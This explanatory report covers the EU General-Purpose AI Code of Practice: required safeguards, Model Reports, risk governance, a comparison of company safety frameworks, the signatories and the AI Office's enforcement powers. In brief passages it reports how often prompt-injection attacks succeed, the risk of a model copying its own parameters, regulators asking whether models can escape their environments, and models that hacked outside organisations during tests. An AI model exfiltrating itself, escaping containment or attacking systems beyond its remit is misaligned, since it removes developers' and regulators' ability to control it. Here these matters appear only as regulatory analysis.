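Alder may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict, postpone or withdraw the release.

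Leading developers have already taken precautions of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

The Code requires safeguards to be robust against people who try to defeat them. This is difficult with present methods. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model instructions designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time if they have ten attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, then:

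1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

A safeguard that stops 93% of individual attempts, like Alder's, still fails about half the time against someone who tries ten times, and the gang in Alder's scenario would not give up after one attempt. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

Alder must also protect the model's parameters from theft, since a thief could run the model without any filters. At a minimum, its security has to withstand insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Insiders include the model itself, which might copy its own parameters elsewhere. If Alder expects stronger attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, it has to prepare for them too. The Code exempts a model from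 the security rules if a more capable one is already free to download.

### The Model Report

Alder must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. In it, Alder explains in detail why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. Alder includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the Office can form its own view. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Alder can redact information only where national security law requires it.

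The Code does not require Alder to wait for the Office's approval. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as it submits a shorter version without delay. This avoids holding up a launch while officials read a long technical document. But if they find a serious mistake in it, the public may already be using the model.

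The public sees much less than the AI Office. Alder has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can leave sensitive commercial information out of them.

### Monitoring and updates

After release, Alder has to watch for signs that its assessment was wrong. It might collect complaints from users, pay people who find flaws or search online forums for evidence of misuse. It must also give outside researchers free access for testing. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office showed companies how data on real-world use could help with this monitoring.

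Before giving the model a new tool that would substantially increase its capabilities, Alder must complete a new assessment and update the Model Report. If someone discovers a way around the filters, Alder has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. Regardless, it must generally update the reports for its most capable models every six months. It must report serious incidents separately, and the deadline for the first report ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

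Alder can save work on a later model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks or create materially different risk scenarios. If it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk, Alder can skip the outside evaluation and the public summary. The older model need not have gone through the full process if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 and there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

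### Who inside the company is responsible?

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns the people who manage risk within a company. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification. The measure divides risk management into four responsibilities, which the company must describe in its Framework. The Code presumes that a company complies with the measure if it assigns them roughly as follows.

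| Responsibility | Task | Who could do it at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage each model's risks and respond to incidents | The head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | A chief risk officer with no responsibility for research or products |
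| Assurance | Advise the board on whether risk management is adequate | The head of internal audit |

Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler arrangement.

The last three roles resemble the "three lines of defence" that banks and other companies use. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that the research team report to the chief executive, while the risk managers and internal auditors report to the board or its committees.

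At Alder, the head of research might argue that a model that scores 24% belongs in tier 1. The chief risk officer, who has no product launch to worry about, could insist on the safety margin and take the disagreement to the board. But the Code does not give the risk officer a veto, so a board that wants to release the model can still overrule the objection.

Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible for risk must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this may include anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against staff who inform the authorities about risks. The European Commission report sets priorities for all three measures and gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It bases them on the Code's wording and purpose and on practice in other safety-critical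 industries.

### What do companies' own frameworks contain?

Several companies had published safety frameworks before the Code existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of them. It covers twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework. Six others that made the same promise, including Mistral, had not published theirs.

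The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher initially scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores.

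Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place calls for some caution.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

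| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Some of the largest gaps are in areas that the Code requires companies to address. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Eight scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, often relying on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Seven companies had no commitment to internal audits of AI risk, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. The companies did better on procedures for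 deciding whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

Some frameworks also became weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of AI doubling the pace of AI research, but later replaced this with a "substantial" acceleration. Neither company clearly explained these changes. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause development and published its reasons. This was too late for the study to score the new version.

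The study measures how well companies describe their commitments in public, so a company with good internal procedures would score low if its framework were vague, and could score high with an impressive framework that it ignores. The researchers also did not design their criteria to test compliance with the Code, and companies may send the AI Office more detailed documents than they publish. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which the study did not score. A score of 18% therefore does not show that a company is breaking EU law. But a company that sent the Office a framework with the same gaps would find it hard to show that it follows the Code.

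A more recent review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), finds similar differences between the frameworks but does not score them. Several companies added sections on manipulation or misaligned AI in 2025. They still define their risk tiers differently, test at different intervals and leave different margins between test results and thresholds. Some commit to deleting a dangerous model's parameters, while others would only pause its development.

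### Should companies set their own limits?

The case against letting companies set their own limits starts with their incentives. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of euros on a model has a strong reason to judge the model's risks acceptable. It also defines "acceptable", and can change the definition when a model gets too close to the limit. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether this happened with the weakened frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found.

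Competition adds to the problem because some frameworks contain a "marginal risk" clause, which lets a company take its competitors' behaviour into account. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable clauses. If every company reasons this way, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

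The comparison has some merit, because withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations do not systematically measure what a new model adds to existing tools. A company that relies on the argument should at least have to measure this. CADE reported that in July 2026 the AI Office told companies they should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

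The main argument for letting companies set the limits is that regulators do not know enough to set them. The companies have the models, the test results and most of the specialists. A threshold written into law might be out of date within months, or apply to a test that new models can recognise. The study gives this argument some support, because even a company that copied the best existing practice on analysing risks and setting limits would score only 39%. This suggests that nobody yet has good methods for the Commission to impose.

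The argument is much less convincing for governance, where the peer ceiling is 75% and the median only 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and the Commission does not need to understand language models to insist on them.

It also conflates the technical question of whether a model could help cause a disaster with the non-technical question of how large a disaster is intolerable. The companies' current answers to the second question differ widely. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company specified what probability of such an event it would accept.

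The Commission could set a common definition of severe harm and require every company to state the probability it considers acceptable, while letting companies choose their own tests. The resulting estimates would be rough, but the AI Office could compare them, and a company that accepted ten times the risk of its competitors would have to explain why.

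## Who writes the detailed rules, and are they binding?

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk on a single page, and words such as "adequate" leave most of the detail unspecified.

EU product law usually sets general requirements and leaves the details to technical standards. The law on toys, for example, requires a toy to be safe for children, and standards supply the measurements and tests. Parliament and the Council had a further reason to keep the AI Act general. A test chosen when they approved it in spring 2024 might well be too easy for the models of late 2026. But someone still has to decide what "adequate" means, and companies need to know whether they may disagree.

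### From the Act down to the Code

Six kinds of document contain the rules for general-purpose models. The table ranks them roughly by legal force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal force | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Binds every provider | Amended once, in July 2026 |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Binding | The 10^25 threshold is unchanged |
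| Implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding | No common rules that replace the Code |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but creates a presumption of compliance | No sign of one for general-purpose models |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Do not bind companies or courts | Published in July 2025 |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | Voluntary, with no presumption of compliance | Published in July 2025 |

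The Commission can use a delegated act to change certain details of the Act itself, such as the computation threshold. Implementing acts set uniform rules for applying the law. Representatives of the member states vote on a draft implementing act before the Commission can use it to adopt common rules for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code. Under the original Article 56 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), approval could give a code "general validity" in the EU, though the Act never explained what that would mean for companies that had not signed. According to a summary of the deal between the European Parliament and Council, the Commission can now write common rules only if it finds a code inadequate. So as long as the Commission is satisfied with the Code, it cannot impose the same rules on companies that refuse to sign without a new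 law from Parliament and Council.

A harmonised standard is voluntary too, but it protects a company much better than the Code does. If Alder, the invented company from the previous section, followed such a standard, the Commission would have to presume that Alder met the duties the standard covered unless someone showed otherwise. The Code offers no such presumption, and under the Act companies can rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is available.

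The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, but they restrict the Commission, which would struggle to justify fining a company for following them. The Code ranks below the guidelines because it is meant to be read in accordance with the AI Office's guidance.

### How thirteen experts wrote the Code

The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with a meeting of almost a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. They commented on the text but did not vote on it. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, drawing on contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Asianet Newsable's *EU releases AI code as Alphabet, OpenAI review participation*. Nine of the thirteen, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, were responsible for the safety chapter.

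One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three dealt with systemic risk. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants could respond through a survey and in meetings. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also lists separate workshops for model developers among the channels for feedback. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 under *Article 56*, but the final version came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

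The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included key performance indicators, some of them numerical, for checking whether a company had carried out a measure. The experts described these as preliminary, and the final Code has none. Removing them made the Code shorter and gave companies more freedom, but it left the AI Office with fewer fixed criteria for judging whether a company had fallen short.

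The list of risks that companies must assess also shrank. The first draft required every company to assess large-scale discrimination. The third moved it to a separate list of risks for companies to consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the draft narrowed what they had agreed. The final version partly reversed the change by requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights.

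In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts admit to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but call the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They wrote the chapter for about five to 15 companies, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. If the computation threshold stays where it is, many more companies could eventually have to follow a process meant for a few of the largest. The experts therefore asked the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest.

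### Who has signed, and who has refused?

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of all three chapters. The large American ones are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

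The list of signatories used to be longer. It had 26 names at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 in February 2026. Accexible, a small firm, was still on the Commission's list in April but was gone by September. The Commission does not explain departures on its page. The departures probably make little difference to the control of systemic risk, since Mistral and all the large American signatories remain.

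Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions overreach. It must therefore show in another way that it meets its copyright and transparency duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention five-day deadlines or €1 million attackers and does not expressly require outside evaluators. But a voluntary code can reasonably be more specific than the law, especially when a company is free to propose an alternative. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept, because a company that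 rejects the Code is left with the vaguer wording of the Act.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list either. The US government objected to the Code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

### What does a signature change?

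All providers have the same legal duties, whether or not they sign the Code. The Commission and the AI Board have both judged the Code adequate for showing compliance, so a signatory can point to it. The Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and says they earn more trust by being open about their methods. Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 101 of the Act supports the claim about fines, since it requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when setting a fine.

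A company that does not sign the Code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil the Act. The Commission suggests a *gap analysis*, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, including questions about changes made during a model's life.

Suppose that Alder has a competitor, Birch, which has not signed the Code. Both test a new model for its ability to attack computer networks. Alder gives its testers the Code's 20 business days and can expect few questions about that choice. Birch gives its testers eight because it has automated most of the work. This testing may be good enough, but Birch has to demonstrate that, and the gap analysis draws the Office's attention to the 12-day difference.

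In practice, even companies that reject the Code are measured against it, so it has more influence than its position in the table suggests. But it binds signatories less than the word "commitment" implies. They can withdraw at any time, and breaking the Code is not in itself illegal. To fine a signatory for inadequate testing, the Commission must show that the company also broke the Act.

A company can also sign the safety chapter if it has no model with systemic risk, even if it never plans to build one. It must then specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to. Signing could help a small developer reassure customers, though it would be expensive.

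### Changing the rules after 2025

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It can also propose updates when the technology or the risks change. But an update does not automatically apply to the companies that signed the earlier version. The Commission will invite them to sign the new one, and they can decline.

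The experts who wrote the safety chapter had asked for a faster process, with regular reviews and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The Commission has said only that it may propose a streamlined process "as needed". There is no public sign of an emergency procedure or any amendment to the Code, although several incidents of the kind the Code is meant to prevent occurred in 2026.

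So far the AI Office has refined the Code mainly by explaining it. One example is the European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility within companies. Another is the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office has chaired since February 2026. Its July meeting covered marginal-risk clauses and what companies must tell copyright holders about the programs that collect training data from websites, according to CADE. Such advice can follow within weeks of a problem, but it does not oblige a company to rewrite its framework.

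Standards could eventually replace the Code, but they are far from ready. European work on AI standards has concentrated on high-risk systems, and even that fell behind schedule. The Code's safety chapter (Samwald et al.) allows signatories to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. A company could use one to organise its risk management, for instance, but would not gain the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a European harmonised standard.

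The AI Board met twice in autumn 2026. On 17 September, the Commission briefed the member states on recent incidents and enforcement, and they discussed a plan for facilities to test the hacking abilities of advanced models (Caimmi, 2026, *AI Board*). They also considered lending staff from national authorities to the EU's data protection supervisor. The 18 November meeting again covered new capabilities and incidents, as well as the automation of AI research, but much of the agenda concerned industrial policy and national work on other parts of the Act. The published accounts of the two meetings do not mention a revision of the Code for general-purpose models.

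Under a change made at the November meeting, the Board's members will elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Ireland chaired both autumn meetings because it held the Council presidency, which passes to another country every six months. A longer term should help the Board follow slow work such as a review of the Code.

The Advisory Forum started late, first meeting on 19 June 2026, eleven months after the Code was finished. That April, 35 organisations and researchers had complained that the AI Office had given no clear timetable for the Forum, although it was the only formal channel for civil society under the Act (EDRi, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, 2026). The Forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, and the European standards bodies have permanent seats (European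 Commission, *AI Advisory Forum*). At the second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and discussed whether to advise on AI agents or AI companions (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, 2026). The Forum has not yet visibly influenced the rules for the most advanced models.

### Did companies write their own rules?

The Commission itself supplied some of the evidence for this charge. IAPP quoted Commissioner Henna Virkkunen recommending the Code to companies when it came out: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." Developers had separate workshops during the drafting and got a taskforce afterwards. Civil society groups also took part in the drafting, but they didn't get a permanent forum until the following summer.

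Independent experts, not the companies, wrote the Code, and the Commission and the member states then had to judge it adequate. Google and Meta both criticised the drafts in public, and the final text contains commitments that few developers would have volunteered, such as giving officials an unredacted framework. The experts did need the companies' help, because the companies had most of the experience with testing advanced models.

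The companies had influence mostly because they were free to refuse to sign. A voluntary code would have been of little use if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all rejected it, so the experts had to write something these companies would accept. That pressure would have existed even without the workshops, and it will return with every update because the companies have to sign again.

The record so far does not support the Code's defenders, who reply that experts can revise it faster than politicians can amend a law. Lawmakers have amended the Act once since July 2025, while the Code has not yet changed. The Code took about nine months to write. The Omnibus took a little over eight, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). This speed comparison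 is somewhat unfair, since the Omnibus mostly postponed deadlines and lawmakers were in a hurry, whereas the experts started with almost nothing.

A better defence is that parts of the Code get stricter as methods improve, even if nobody edits the text. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that keeps using the methods of 2025 will gradually stop complying. However, someone has to notice that it no longer complies. In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results itself.

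The Commission has one way to put pressure on the signatories. The AI Office and the Board must keep evaluating the Code, and if the Commission found it inadequate, it could replace the Code with common rules that would bind Meta and xAI as well as the companies that signed. Those rules would need the member states' support and might take many months. But the possibility gives companies a reason to accept a stricter update, if they believe the Commission would declare its own Code inadequate.

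## What can the AI Office do to a company that breaks the rules?

The European Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, test the model, order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market, and impose a fine. The AI Office carries out most of this work, and the Commission adopts the formal decisions. The Act grants the powers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

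*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: requests for information, evaluations and orders. The Commission can use all three without opening formal proceedings. It must open them only if it may want to fine the company.

### How a case starts

The AI Office can look into a company on its own initiative, for example because of something it reads in a Model Report. Article 89 also gives downstream providers the right to complain about the maker of a model they use. Suppose a firm builds hospital software on the model from Alder, the invented company in the earlier examples, and Alder refuses to explain what the model cannot do. The firm can send the Office a complaint setting out the facts and the provisions it thinks Alder has broken. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to drop them, it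 must first hear the firm's views.

In August 2026 the AI Office launched three reporting channels, according to the European Commission. One is for downstream providers like the hospital software firm. Another is for whistleblowers who work with providers of models or systems. The third is open to anyone but covers only AI systems that the Office supervises, so a member of the public can use it to report Alder's chatbot but not the model inside it.

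For systemic risk, whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these sources. A hospital software firm can tell when documentation is missing, but only someone inside Alder would know that the company had cut its safety tests short.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal test for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Lawmakers expected alerts to lead to follow-ups such as investigations, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* page.

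The Panel's rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), make an alert fairly hard to issue because a majority of all members, currently 31 of 60, must vote for it. The Office must then decide whether to use its powers within two weeks of receiving all the information it has asked for. It must inform the AI Board before it acts. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the rules do not require it to explain why.

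The Panel may also struggle to get evidence. A member in charge of a Panel task can ask the Office to demand information from a company, with the support of a third of the members (20 out of 60). The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, though here it must give reasons. If the company replies, only the member in charge and up to two colleagues may see the answer. An alert that relied on that answer would need at least 28 votes from members who had not seen it.

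Panel members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This protects the Panel's credibility but excludes many of the people who know the most advanced models best. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they would apparently have to prepare an alert on their own initiative in their spare time. Although the Panel's rules date from March 2025, it first met only shortly before enforcement began in August 2026.

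### Requests for information

The Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a *structured dialogue*, a formal discussion with the company, before sending the request. Lawyers can answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

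It is less clear what happens if a company does not answer. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. If the company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request as a formal decision, which the company must answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which a company that does not answer risks a fine only after a second request.

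The Act itself is stricter, because Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, without mentioning a second one. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, treats refusal as an offence in its own right. A company that ignored the first request would depend mainly on the Commission choosing to ask again before fining it.

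If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so.

### Who received the first requests?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Published accounts differ on who received them, partly because the Commission has not named any of the companies.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the most detailed account in an interview with Euractiv two days later. She said that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, and more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives "more than 30" as the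 total number of recipients, but that figure seems to refer to the copyright questions. The Commission has not said how many companies received the security questions.

Virkkunen said the security questions concerned:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
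- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

In October she added that the Office had also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the EU, gives a slightly different account from Virkkunen's in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He describes a request to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. The two accounts are compatible if the Office sent a common letter and added the security questions where they applied.

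It is less clear which advanced developers received requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Agence Europe likewise reported that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contacts with the Office, according to Cornelißen. But in October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

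Both descriptions can be true if the security questions went to advanced developers that had limited their contact with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with the Commission that summer, so they may not have been among the first recipients. They later received requests about models that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews revealed those inquiries on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates the requests to that month. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, while Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings.

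Christoph had suggested in May that the Office could send requests to every signatory of the Code, which would have created a routine and revealed gaps early. The Office instead started with companies outside its informal dialogue. This saved work and rewarded cooperation, but it meant that the Office at first had the fewest formal answers from the companies it talked to most. A formal request has two advantages over an informal meeting: the Office warns the company that a misleading answer can bring a fine, and it gets a dated written record.

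### Commitments and orders

Before ordering a company to do anything, the AI Office may invite it to a structured dialogue. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers measures against that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law.

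The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly.

If dialogue fails or the Office skips it, the Commission can issue an order. The European Commission's *Article 93* page uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. It can tell a provider to:

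- comply with Article 53, which contains the ordinary duties of all providers, or Article 54, which requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The list does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Suppose officials learn that Alder keeps its model's parameters on a poorly protected server. Cybersecurity is an Article 55 duty, so the power to enforce Articles 53 and 54 does not cover it. The Commission could order better protection as a way of reducing risk, but only after evaluating the model and finding serious cause for concern. It could order the model's withdrawal without meeting that condition, subject only to the general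 rule that every measure must be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, Article 93 sets fewer conditions for withdrawing Alder's model than for making Alder secure its server.

Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this. The Commission can work around it by accepting a binding commitment from Alder or by threatening a fine, since the article on fines covers breaches of any relevant provision. But a company that wanted to resist an order could still argue the point in court.

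Withdrawal and recall are the most drastic measures. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to end the use of copies customers already have. For a model that runs only on its maker's servers, both would mean cutting off access from the EU. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised this possibility for "extreme cases" when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents.

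Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises European developers to build their products so that they can switch to another model. A recall would also be difficult for the Commission, because withdrawing Alder's model would harm the hospital software firm that had complained about Alder, along with every other European company that had built its product on the model.

### Emergency measures

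The 2026 procedural regulation also lets the Commission order *interim measures* before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that a breach of the Act appears likely at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. If officials found a dangerous mistake in the Model Report of a model already on sale, they could act within days instead of months.

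The power to impose interim measures may not survive a legal challenge, however. The Act's articles on general-purpose models authorise the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine, but they do not mention interim measures. A company could argue that blocking a product is a new power, which only Parliament and the Council can grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only explains how to do so quickly. The article on fines does not mention interim measures either, so the penalty for ignoring one is also open to dispute.

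### The company's rights in a formal case

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product inspections. RGPD's *Article 94* page summarises these as the rights to know about a procedure, present arguments and challenge the outcome. Under the general law, an authority must state the exact grounds for an order and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing it. In an emergency, the authority can issue the order first and hear the company afterwards.

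A case that may end in a fine has stricter rules. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. Each page can have up to 4,700 characters, so the reply can be about 40,000 words long, not counting annexes of supporting evidence. The Commission can extend the deadline if the company asks in time and gives good reasons.

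The company can also see the evidence against it. Its own staff receive the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read every document without redactions, but they may not tell the company what the confidential parts contain. Neither group can see the Commission's internal documents. These limits protect competitors and downstream firms that supplied sensitive information, but the company's engineers might be unable to answer a technical claim that only their outside experts had read.

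The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. The period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information or inviting the company to a structured dialogue. Even with restarts, the limit is ten years, not counting time in court.

### How large can the fine be?

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

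0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The maximum fine could therefore ruin a small developer, while a company with €50 billion in annual sales would lose about 11 days' revenue. The Commission must keep every fine proportionate, which should protect small companies from paying the full €15 million for a minor breach.

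If a developer belongs to a larger group, its maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, takes it to be the whole group's. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum percentage is lower than under the EU's Digital Services Act (6%) or its data protection law, the GDPR (4%).

The Commission can impose a fine only if the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on models, ignored a request for information or answered it falsely, failed to carry out an order, or refused access for an evaluation. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four violations, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access.

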